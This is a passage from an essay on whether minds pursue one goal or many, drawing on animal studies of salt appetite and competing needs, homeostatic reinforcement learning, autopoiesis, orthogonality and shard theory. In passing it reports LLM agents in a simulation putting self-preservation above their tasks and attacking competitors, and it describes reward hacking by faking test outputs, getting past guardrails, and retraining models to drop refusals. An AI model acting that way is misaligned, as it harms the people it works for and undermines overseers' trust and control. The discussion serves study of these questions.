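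*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes another kind of layering, in which larger parts of a body pursue larger goals. A single cell regulates its chemistry over a few thousandths of a millimetre and a few minutes. Groups of cells can restore a whole organ, as when an axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a limb. In newts, a kidney tubule is normally eight to ten cells around. When researchers gave the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them built the same tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself, leaving a hollow in the middle.

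Pezzulo and Levin call the tube's shape a goal in the cybernetic sense, a preferred state that a system moves towards. This is closer to a thermostat's set point than to a dieter's plan, since the cells presumably don't want to build a kidney. So some of the layering comes from using the word "goal" for several different things. But even if we count only what the whole animal seeks or avoids, it is still driven by hunger, thirst, pain, fear, attachment and much else.

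Heylighen's central claim is that this hierarchy never combines everything into a "one-dimensional utility function". He argues that the selectors act locally, on different parts of a problem and over different lengths of time. For example, the lining of the gut absorbs sugar without anything weighing this against the person's plans. When selectors in the brain conflict, he compares the result to a discussion among stakeholders that takes place in the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists propose as the forum for conscious reflection.

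This argument works well for selectors that never compete, but it is less convincing for those that control the same movements. An animal cannot walk towards a water hole and away from the lion beside it, so something has to determine which way it goes. Calling that process a discussion doesn't tell us whether the brain adds up the considerations or acts on the most urgent one. Heylighen himself describes a consciously chosen goal as one that "scores high" on a person's value system, which is hard to take literally without some sort of score.

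He also argues that people can't say how they weigh their goals against each other. Someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability. Even with a complete list of 24 such criteria, they could not say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, or whether the criteria can be added together at all. He seems right that people can't state these weights, but an observer could try to estimate them from what people buy. The estimate might fail, though a buyer's inability to state the weights doesn't show that it will.

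### A goal as a set of limits

Ashby's idea of keeping many connected variables within limits is an alternative to maximising. For a mammal, the variables might include body temperature, blood sugar and the amount of water in the body. If *x*ᵢ is the current value of variable *i*, the goal is met when

*a*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the lowest and highest acceptable values. The variables are connected because correcting one can disturb another. Sweating lowers a person's temperature, for example, but it also uses up water. There is no extra credit for being further inside the limits, so an animal that is warm, fed and watered can lie down.

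Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. An introduction to his *Principles of the self-organizing system* describes how it kept a few essential variables in a safe range. If the environment pushed them out of that range, a second level of the machine randomly reset the connections of the first. The homeostat survived if the new arrangement worked and "expired" if it didn't. It only had to detect whether the current arrangement was keeping the variables in range, and did not have to find the best one.

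Limits can still be expressed as a very crude utility function, which gives every outcome inside the limits a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) defines success as an outcome that falls within a "goal-set", but also allows for success measured on a numerical scale, using the root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared value).

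The two ways of measuring success differ when an animal can't keep everything within limits. If it must become either too cold or too thirsty, both outcomes are outside the goal-set, so the limits don't determine which is worse, whereas a full ranking would. To find out which measure fits animals better, we need to know what they do when their needs change or conflict.

### Salt that becomes attractive overnight

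Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but they seek it out when they are short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats must first learn that salt has become pleasant.

Researchers put a tube in each rat's mouth to deliver a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Just before each dose, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A different lever and sound came before a dose of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

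After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without delivering any salt or sugar. The rats had never been short of sodium before, and had always found this salt disgusting. But they approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so they had not simply become more excitable.

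The researchers let the rats taste the salt again only after this. The rats now mostly responded with the tongue movements and paw licking they normally make to sweet things. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever. They had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the test, but they had been free to drink a weaker one and could have learned something about salt from it, so their sudden attraction to the lever is clearer evidence than the later loss of that attraction.

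Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt. When short of sodium, they drank the bitter or sour liquid even though it contained no salt and they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. But *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* points to an apparent conflict with research on "incentive learning", in which animals often have to experience a reward in a new bodily state before they change how hard they work for it. The instant change in the rats' behavior might apply to approaching a cue, but not to every action that once produced the reward.

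The same reversal appears in the brain. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gave six rats sugar water or salt water and recorded their dopamine neurons, which respond strongly to rewards. They tested each rat once in a normal state and once when it was short of sodium. In the normal state, the rats stopped licking when salt water arrived, and the neurons' activity fell below its usual level. When the rats were short of sodium, they licked the salt water vigorously, and the neurons responded to it even more than to sugar water. They licked for sugar water as much as in the normal state.

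People are familiar with milder versions of this. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* lists three examples: food tastes better when we are hungry, water is better when we are thirsty, and warmth is more pleasant when we are cold. This effect is called alliesthesia.

These results rule out a simple model in which an animal stores one value for salt and consults it each time. They are less of a problem for the claim that its goals are fixed. If we describe the rat's goal as tasting nice things and avoiding nasty ones, then the list of nice things changed overnight. If we describe it as keeping sodium near a set point, then only the means changed. The second description is simpler, but it is a biologist's, since the rat presumably knows nothing about sodium balance and the salt itself became attractive to it. The distinction between final and instrumental goals is clear when a person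 files a tax return, but it is hard to apply to a drive that evolution shaped as a means and the animal experiences as an end.

### Hungry and thirsty mice

The salt experiments changed one need at a time. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea et al., 2023) studied two needs in direct competition. Aristotle raised this problem when he asked whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would remain stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers used a donkey as the example, known as Buridan's ass.

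The researchers kept 15 mice short of both food and water and put two spouts within equally easy reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. When a smell signalled that both were available, the mouse chose one by licking it and received a small amount. Each session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both.

They considered three strategies that a mouse might follow:

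- Satisfy one need completely, then turn to the other.
- Serve whichever need is greater until the two are equal, then alternate regularly.
- Choose at random until satisfied.

None of these matched the mice's behaviour in the 22 sessions. The mice chose the same thing many times in a row, then suddenly switched, at moments that looked random. A mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its hunger and thirst did. The researchers measured those needs by how much more food and water the mouse went on to consume before stopping. When the two needs were roughly balanced, mice repeated their previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. As the other need grew, they became more likely to switch, but the chance of repeating generally stayed above 80 per cent.

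The researchers also created thirst artificially by using light to activate neurons that normally respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. This made mice that were hungry but not thirsty more likely to switch from food to water, though they did not always switch. When they did, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Recordings from across the brain showed that about a fifth of neurons carried information about the coming choice before the smell appeared. Richman and colleagues modelled these choices as a state that drifts randomly over a landscape with two valleys, one for food and one for water. Hunger and thirst change the depth of each valley, and the drift eventually carries the state from one to the other.

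This is a problem for the idea that an animal compares its needs at every moment and serves the larger one. It is a weaker objection to a single ranking. When the two needs are equal, food and water are tied in the ranking, and repeating the last choice breaks the tie as well as any other rule. Even when the needs are unequal, persistence makes sense if switching usually takes time or effort. The spouts were equally easy to reach, but outside the laboratory food and water may be far apart, and a mouse that switched after every mouthful would spend much of its time walking between them. One could therefore add a penalty for switching, and some randomness, to the mouse's utility function. The function would then fit the mouse's behaviour better, though partly because we had built that behaviour into it.

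### Turning many drives into one reward

There is a more systematic way to defend the single number. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the same bodily variables as Ashby, but they give each one a set point and measure how far the body as a whole is from all of them. They call this distance the drive:

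*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the current level of variable *i*, *s*ᵢ is its set point, and *n* and *m* are numbers that control how strongly large shortages count. The reward for eating or drinking something is how much it reduces *D*.

With *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared distances from the set points. Suppose an animal has set points of 10 for both energy and water. Its energy is at 4 and its water at 8, so its drive is 6² + 2² = 40. Eating food that provides three units of energy raises its energy to 7 and lowers its drive to 3² + 2² = 13, so the food is worth 40 − 13 = 27.

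Now suppose the energy is at 9 and the water at 4. The drive is 1² + 6² = 37. The same food takes energy up to 12, which is two units too high, and the drive rises to 2² + 6² = 40. The food is now worth −3. Its value to the animal has reversed, but the rule that produces that value hasn't changed. Salt appetite fits the same pattern, because more salt moves a normal rat away from its set point for sodium and a deficient rat towards it.

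The loss in the second case comes entirely from overshooting on energy. The animal's thirst makes no difference, because the water term is 36 both before and after the meal. In real animals, though, one need often suppresses another. For example, hunger reduces sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin get this effect by choosing *n* greater than *m*, and *m* greater than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal with its energy at 4 and its water at 8 gains about 26.4 from three units of food. If the animal is thirstier, with its water also at 4, it gains only about 13.8 from the same food, roughly half as much.

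They also prove that collecting these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable, as long as the animal discounts the future, which means that it gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. If each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, which is less than 1, then for any path that ends at the set points

total discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

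where *D*₀ is the drive at the start and the total on the right counts the drive after each step. Since the animal can't change where it starts, the path with the most reward is also the path with the least deviation. Take γ = 0.9 and a starting drive of 40. An animal that goes from 40 to 13 and then to 0 earns 27 + 0.9 × 13 = 38.7. One that goes from 40 to 30 and then to 0 earns 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37, because it stays uncomfortable for longer. Without discounting both would earn exactly 40, and the animal would have no reason to hurry.

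The model still allows for vicarious selectors such as taste, which it treats as one input to the single number. Food takes time to digest, so the animal has to estimate from taste and smell how the food will affect its body. This would explain why thirsty animals in an older experiment learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contained energy but contains none.

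### Whether an animal computes the number

Homeostatic reinforcement learning shows that many drives can share one objective even when the value of each reward keeps changing. The objective stays fixed as long as the set points do, and it is fairly simple to state, although a realistic version would need a long list of variables.

However, the formula has to weigh needs against each other, and the example implicitly treated a unit of energy as equal to a unit of water. If we measured water in units half the size, a shortage of 2 would become a shortage of 4 and count four times as much in the sum of squares. Choosing the units therefore sets the weights that Heylighen asked about. A modeller can choose units to fit an animal's behaviour, but a good fit would show only that the sum describes the animal's choices. The animal might produce the same choices with several separate mechanisms that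 inhibit one another.

Keramati and Gutkin do suggest that the brain computes this reward, and they have some evidence. Ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which signal that the body has plenty of energy, inhibit them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to how these neurons respond to salt. Their response reverses when a rat needs salt, which makes them an obvious place to look for a common currency.

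But Verharen and colleagues found that dopamine reflects the change in salt's value without seeming to cause it. Blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons, did not reduce the rats' appetite for salt. Shutting the region down did reduce it, but rats short of sodium still drank a substantial amount of salt water. With the region shut down, food deprivation no longer significantly increased how much sugar water rats drank, and water deprivation no longer significantly increased how much water they drank. The groups had only six or seven rats each, and the different needs were tested in separate experiments. Still, if every need went through one common calculation in this region, we would expect shutting it down to affect them more evenly.

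The mouse results also fit poorly with the simplest version of the model. An animal that always chose the mouthful that most reduced the distance would address its larger shortage until the two were equal, then alternate. This is the second strategy that Richman and colleagues rejected. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learn from experience and choose with some randomness, so the results don't refute the theory outright. But to match the mice, the model would still need something that makes the animals persist, which the distance formula doesn't provide.

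Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge other gaps in their theory. To explain overeating, they add a bonus for very tasty food, unrelated to need. The theory covers only rewards that correspond to some regulated quantity in the body, and they call extending it to rewards such as company or novelty a key challenge. They also note that survival may be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own survival for their offspring. A bird that goes hungry to feed its chicks moves away from its own set points, and the formula has no term for the benefit to the chicks.

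## The claim that goals cannot be separated from the rest of a mind

In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an animal's needs are a list of quantities with set points, which someone could in principle write down and alter one by one. Some critics of simple objectives disagree, and hold that a creature's goals are a feature of how the whole creature is organised and are not stored in any part of it. If their view is true of every mind, nobody could combine a scientist's understanding of the world with the goal of making paperclips.

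### Organisms and air conditioners

Much of this view rests on autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the way a living thing continually makes and repairs its own parts. For example, a cell's proteins help build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the proteins together so they can keep working. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* traces the idea back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that the parts of an organism are possible only through their relation to the whole.

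Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, uses self-production to explain why animals have purposes of their own and machines don't. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant, and the explanation can stop there because the elephant doesn't exist to serve anyone else's purpose. The pump in an air conditioner circulates cooling fluid, which is good for the air conditioner only in the sense that it helps it cool a room for its owner. Nicholson calls organisms "intrinsically purposive" and machines "extrinsically purposive".

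Whether anyone could remove or replace a purpose is a separate question from whose purposes a thing serves. It comes up in *The Organism as a System* (Nicholson, 2026), which revives the ideas of the biologist Paul Weiss. In this account, people assemble a machine from existing pieces and can take it apart again, while an organism is more like a spider's web, where breaking one thread changes the shape of the rest. No single part of an organism directs the others, so the division of a computer into software and hardware doesn't apply to it. But Nicholson adds that processes an organism repeats often can become fixed mechanisms, much as a stream cuts its own channel, and biologists can then study them more or less separately from the rest.

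So even in organisms, the separability of goals seems to be a matter of degree. The injections that made rats want salt overnight did not change their behaviour towards sugar. A holist, who thinks goals belong to the whole organisation, can answer that the injections only triggered a state the rat's body was already equipped to produce, and that nobody has made a rat want something arbitrary, such as paperclips.

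### Heylighen's premises

Heylighen builds this picture of organisms into an argument about intelligence in general. It has four premises:

1. Values arise from autopoiesis. A living thing dies if its self-production stops, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad.
2. Evolution has spread these values through the whole body and brain, in the many vicarious selectors, and has not put them in a separate "value" module.
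3. Values decide what is relevant. They determine which features of the world an animal notices and which possibilities it considers.
4. A mind that kept its knowledge apart from its values would lack this filter, and would have more possibilities to consider than any computer could search.

The third premise links biology to intelligence. A foul smell is both unpleasant and a prediction that eating the food will make you ill. Similarly, an animal's vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Heylighen concludes that a creature's knowledge already reflects its needs. Perhaps the clearest example is the bacterium in which one receptor both detects a chemical and triggers the response to it.

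The fourth premise is what makes the argument apply to machines as well as animals.

### The frame problem

Suppose a household robot has to fetch milk from the fridge. Opening the door lets out cold air and turns on a light, but it doesn't change the colour of the walls or the number of chairs in the next room. People ignore the walls and the chairs without deciding to. A robot that reasons from a complete description of the house has to work out, fact by fact, what the action would change and whether the change matters, which takes time even when the fact turns out to be irrelevant.

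This is a version of the frame problem. The term originally referred to a narrower puzzle in logic about how to describe an action without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Heylighen uses it to mean that it is impossible to examine every sequence of events that might be relevant in a realistically complex world.

The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length, since *b* options at each step give *b*ⁿ sequences of *n* steps. Heylighen assumes that a chess game has about 30 possible moves at each turn and lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. This is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ possible word sequences, a one followed by 2,000 zeros. Outside games and texts, there is no fixed list of options to count.

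On this account, people and animals cope because their values rule out nearly all the possibilities in advance. A mind that had to build a neutral model of the world before consulting a separate list of goals would never reach the goals.

### What a chess program can do without

Chess programs are a counterexample, because they choose moves without comparing 10⁸⁸ games. A traditional program looks some moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a rule that estimates how good they are, and chooses the move that leads to the best one it can force. It can also skip many lines of play without changing its choice. Once it finds that a move would lose its queen, and it already has a safer move available, it needn't examine the opponent's other replies. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, involves 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. With this shortcut, the program needs to score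 fewer than 54,000 final positions if it considers the moves in the best order.

Deep Blue, which searched in broadly this way, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its search was also separate from its scoring rule. If a programmer reversed the sign of every score, the same kind of search would look for ways to get itself checkmated. Arbital makes this sort of division when it splits paperclip-making into two questions: how many paperclips a given policy would lead to, and how to find a policy that leads to many.

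Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, but he can reply that most real decisions have no rulebook that lists the legal moves. He also points out that shortcuts depend heavily on the problem they are made for. A rule that gives points for queens and for a well-protected king contains a lot of knowledge about what is worth having in chess. If the aim were to finish with as many pawns as possible, someone would have to rewrite much of the rule.

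The second answer seems right, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. The program assigns a high value to its queen because queens help to win games. Its sense of what is relevant consists of instrumental values, and a single final goal could have shaped all of them. A paperclip maximiser could learn in the same way to pay attention to the price of steel and ignore birdsong. It would need an enormous number of these habits, and would probably have to learn them from experience, but it wouldn't need any other final goal. Knowledge of what is relevant also carries over from one goal to another. For example, a burglar and a security guard in the same warehouse will both notice an unlocked window.

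Another problem is that the large numbers rule out only exact optimisation. Nobody could find the best of 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, but language models write good ones, as Heylighen says. He also argues that a paperclip maximiser could never remove every obstacle to its plans, because these include termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and fixing one problem can make another worse. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but introduces rust. Railway builders face the same difficulties, and they still build railways by dealing with the most likely problems and repairing what breaks.

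The frame problem is therefore a good argument against taking the expected-utility formula as a literal description of how any mind works. It also supports the idea that an intelligent machine must learn what to ignore. It is a much weaker argument against the possibility of a mind that pursues one goal approximately, using learned habits and rough estimates.

### Borrowed goals

Heylighen draws two conclusions about AI. The first, which follows from autopoiesis alone, is that current AI systems have no intrinsic goals, only the ones that people give them, because they do not produce or maintain themselves. For example, data centre staff keep the electricity on, and if the power failed, the system would stop without doing anything to restore it.

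*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes whether a system evaluates its own activity from whether the standards it has to meet are its own. It concludes that neither is true of language models, because they learn to imitate human text and rely on outside signals to tell good outputs from bad.

Bruiger (2021) takes a more extreme position in *The Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that a true agent's only final goal is its own existence, so the idea of giving it an arbitrary final goal makes no sense. In his view, anything that isn't autopoietic has no goals of its own. If someone ordered Deep Blue to take over the internet to play better chess, the result might be a catastrophe, but Bruiger calls this "an insane human decision, not Deep Blue's". He also allows that people sometimes pursue goals contrary to their own survival, as when someone dies for a cause, which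 makes it hard to see in what sense survival is their only final goal.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which others tend to treat as the same thing. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends to preserve the conditions it needs. It becomes an agent only when something it maintains internally lets it act in anticipation of possible futures. Chemists have made tiny artificial sacs, or vesicles, that grow and reproduce, but López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count them as full agents. Current AI is roughly the opposite, in that it can be very skilled but doesn't maintain itself or produce the mechanisms that give its signals meaning. López-Díaz and Gershenson think a different kind of architecture could change this. Heylighen also expects that AI agents could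 evolve intrinsic values if people let them copy themselves with variations, since the copies best at spreading would become more common.

Even if all of this is right about today's systems, a borrowed goal is not necessarily a weak one. Breeders gave border collies the urge to herd for the breeders' own purposes, yet some of these dogs will try to herd children when there are no sheep. A heat-seeking missile is a starker example because it isn't alive and has no stake in hitting anything, but it still pursues its target. To predict what a system will do, we need to know how persistently it pursues a goal and how well it copes with obstacles. Knowing where the goal came from may help us estimate these, but it isn't enough to determine them.

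A holist would probably reply that origins matter most when things go wrong. The collie gets hungry, looks after itself and finds new ways to do what it wants, whereas the missile is useless once it runs out of fuel. This is a fair point about missiles but less convincing for an AI agent that can write programs and spend money, because keeping itself running may be part of its assigned task. An agent whose job is to keep a website online might pay the electricity bill simply because the website needs power.

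There is some evidence that language models can put survival first even when nobody has asked them to. *OpenLife* (2026) broadly shares the view that such agents automate human tasks and lack autonomy, but it cites a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami that complicates that view. The agents had to gather a scarce resource, and when it ran short, some put self-preservation before their assigned tasks and even attacked competitors. They may have been imitating the many stories in which starving people fight over food, but imitation would be enough to produce the attacks. Heylighen can't easily object to that explanation, since his second conclusion is that language models absorb human values from text, and self-preservation is among the most common of those values.

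### Values learned together with knowledge

According to that second conclusion, the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. A model writes by choosing likely continuations, and which ones are likely depends partly on the values of the people who wrote its training text. In Heylighen's example, a model will probably finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "evil" or "morally wrong", and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". Further training on human ratings makes a model more likely to give answers that are both accurate and decent.

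He applies this to a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production. The model would recall machinery and materials, and a very intelligent one might propose new molecular techniques, but he puts the probability of its suggesting human flesh as a raw material at zero. That is slightly too low, since a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible next word. But he is surely right that the model would respond to an ordinary request with a plan for an ordinary paperclip factory, so an agent that judges every step only by the number of paperclips is a poor description of what happens in that conversation.

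It is harder to accept that a model acquires knowledge and values together. Language models also learn from crime novels, war memoirs and propaganda. To continue a murderer's speech convincingly, a model needs some representation of what the murderer wants, so it can represent a value without otherwise acting on it. Heylighen accepts that different prompts can draw out answers that seem to express inconsistent values, that developers need guardrails against malicious users, and that users sometimes get round them. If a model will explain a poison to a doctor and then, after a clever prompt, to a poisoner, its knowledge of chemistry can serve either purpose.

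Retraining can have more lasting effects than a prompt. People have taken models with publicly available weights and trained them to stop refusing harmful requests, and the altered versions can still translate and write programs. Heylighen gives the fact that models are easier to retrain than people as a reason for optimism. But if developers can correct a model's values while keeping its abilities, someone else could presumably make those values worse in the same way.

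Holists can say that these changes are shallow. A model playing a villain still draws on human ideas of villainy, and a model that no longer refuses requests still relies on everything it learned about what makes an answer useful. Heylighen also predicts that forcing a model to maximise one measure would make it less creative and less intelligent, even at that one task. This could be true, and a fairer test would be to train a model towards something no human has ever wanted and measure how much ability it lost. The result would be relevant to goals that are alien to people, but less relevant to ordinary bad goals, which are common in human writing.

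Training can also move a model away from what human writers would find plausible. When developers reward a model for completing tasks, they strengthen whatever steps led to success, including exploits nobody intended. Heylighen discusses this problem, known as reward hacking. But his argument that each step will follow common sense fits a model trained mainly to continue human text better than one also trained heavily to succeed at tasks.

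### Separability in principle

Part of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that a mind's goals have no separate location with the claim that nobody could change those goals without changing everything else. A goal could be spread across billions of a network's weights and still be fairly easy to alter by further training. Similarly, a song's key isn't in any particular note, but a pianist can change the key and keep the tune. Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis didn't assume that a mind contains a separate utility function, so showing that there isn't one does not refute his defence.

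The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which goals can be inserted. In her view, human intelligence is closely tied to values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She therefore thought it much more likely that a generally intelligent AI's goals would have to develop through its own "social and cultural upbringing".

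The claim was a reasonable prediction about how AI would get its values. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of human culture and then shape its behaviour further, rather than inserting a finished goal into an empty intelligence. The claim is weaker as an argument about what is possible, because it relies on evolved minds, the only ones we know well. Natural selection did not favour keeping an animal's goals in a form that someone else could easily replace, but engineers have a reason to build AI that way, since they want to use the same system for many purposes.

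Defenders of orthogonality also appeal to David Hume's point that no set of facts about the world implies anything about what ought to be. A paperclip maximiser could learn every fact without finding one that logically required it to want something else. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that this point is convincing for the final goal but weak for the process of pursuing it. Heylighen's argument is strongest in roughly the same area, because the values he describes mostly affect which steps a mind considers while pursuing a goal.

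A LessWrong post from April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, offers a different reason to doubt that goals and knowledge can stay apart. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but denies that a mind which reflects on and improves itself would remain tied to a crude goal left over from its training. It draws on Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", which holds that a mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that change as it learns and values that don't. A mind has to express its goals in its own concepts, and learning changes those concepts. For example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips might learn what they are from photographs of bent wire, and later have to decide whether a clip a few atoms across counts.

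Some goals easily survive changes in belief. People still wanted water after chemists discovered that it was H₂O. Other goals don't, as when someone who has spent years trying to please a god stops believing in it. So learning can disturb a goal, but how much depends on the goal and on what the mind learns.

The post goes further and predicts that competition will favour minds that value intelligence for its own sake, because translating an old goal into new concepts takes effort that a rival could put into something else. It concedes that a paperclip maximiser could pursue intelligence as a means and return to paperclips later, but doubts that this arrangement would last through repeated self-improvement and competition. One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence so reliably, pointing to the success of ants. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists results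 that would count against the prediction, including increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets while their concepts change substantially.

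## The view that trained networks hold many context-dependent motives

Some researchers expect training to leave a network with many motives, each of which influences its behaviour only in some situations. They think the network usually wants neither what its developers rewarded it for nor the reward itself. Such a network would resemble an animal that likes salt and sugar but has no interest in reproductive fitness more than it would resemble a paperclip maximiser.

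### What reward does to a network

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people go wrong when they treat reward as a description of a goal. In the simplest algorithms for training a network by reinforcement, the network acts, a reward follows, and the algorithm changes the network's weights by

Δ*θ* = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *θ* is the weights, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, R is the reward, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The last term is the direction of change in the weights that makes that action more likely in that situation. A larger reward moves the weights farther in this direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

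The reward, R, appears in the training rule only as a multiplier. The rule makes whatever the network just did more likely in similar situations, whether or not the network represents reward. Turner gives the example of going for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is close or that it would be fun to see everyone. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to like pizza evenings but not to value activity in their own reward system.

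An obvious objection is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with the reward. If a network is rewarded for reaching an object that is the only red thing in the room, training favours reaching red things as much as getting reward.

Turner's argument applies to algorithms that adjust a network's actions directly, as the formula does. It is less convincing for AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which looks ahead for moves that lead to a win. Winning earns it reward, and it seems fair to call winning its target.

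Turner has also revised part of the 2022 argument. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models train on text about reward and about AIs that seek it. A model might therefore already have thoughts about getting a high score, which training could strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

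Reward hacking is not clear evidence against Turner, because a model can do it without caring about the reward signal. For example, a language model asked to write a program may instead write code that prints the answers the tests expect. It might do this because it wants to pass the tests or because it has a habit of taking shortcuts. Researchers could test whether it cares about reward by making it choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. On Turner's definition, an agent that reliably takes the reward is a reward optimiser.

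### A robot that collects tennis balls

Suppose a tennis club trains a robot to collect balls and rewards it whenever a ball drops into its basket. During training, the stray balls always lie at the foot of the net. At first the robot wanders at random. Sometimes it rolls towards something small and yellow and picks up a ball, and training strengthens its tendency to approach small yellow things. But the robot was also rolling towards the net, so training strengthens that tendency too.

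The two tendencies are useful at different distances. From the far end of the court, a ball is only a few pixels wide, but the net is easy to see. After a few thousand balls, the robot heads for the net to cross most of the court, then heads for the ball.

Then someone hits a ball to the back fence, in the opposite direction from the net. Suppose the net always has a pull of 2, and a ball has a pull of 6 divided by its distance in metres. When the ball is two metres away, its pull is 3, so the robot goes and gets it. At four metres, its pull is only 1.5, so the robot drives to the net instead, even though that ball is the only one in sight.

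The club never rewarded the robot for reaching the net. Someone who knew only what the reward was for would expect it to fetch the ball from any distance. To predict its behaviour at four metres, they would also need to know what the robot had been doing, and where, just before its rewards. The club could probably fix the problem by scattering balls across the court for a few sessions, because driving to the net would then often go unrewarded.

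Suppose the coach gives the reward by pressing a button on a remote control. By Turner's argument, the robot would have no particular interest in the remote, even if it could work out what the button did. It had never done anything with the remote just before a reward, so training had no such behaviour to strengthen. This would change if the robot bumped into the remote early in training and pressed the button by accident.

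### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into an account of human values called shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past reward and activated by particular situations. CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, summarises the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) and gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. With repetition, this forms a friendship shard, which affects what the person does when friends are present or in mind but presumably has little effect on unrelated activities such as parking a car.

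In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but it leaves out top-down influences that may make value learning less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone persuaded by an argument that white lies are wrong may stop telling them both at home and at work in the same week, without having been rewarded for honesty in either place.

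The rats that suddenly wanted salt are also hard to fit into this view. They approached a lever that had only ever been followed by a disgusting taste, so no earlier reward could have strengthened that approach. Their brains must have combined what they had learned about the lever with a new bodily need. The rats' attraction to salt clearly depended on context, so the case doesn't refute the idea that motives do. But it suggests that reward following an action is only one of the ways brains form motives, and an AI that can reason about its situation might form them in other ways too.

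### Wrapper-minds

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, uses the term "wrapper-mind" for the kind of AI assumed in the usual picture of superintelligence. A wrapper-mind has one final goal, and an outer layer of its mind uses all its other abilities to pursue that goal. However sophisticated those abilities are, nothing the AI discovers with them can change the goal.

A paperclip maximiser that plays chess well does so because some part of it is good at finding winning moves. The wrapper, which holds the goal of making paperclips, is used only to judge whether a game of chess would help achieve that goal. The same goes for the system's ability to plan, prove theorems or understand people. All the skill is in parts that pursue narrower aims, so it isn't obvious why an intelligent mind would need the wrapper as well.

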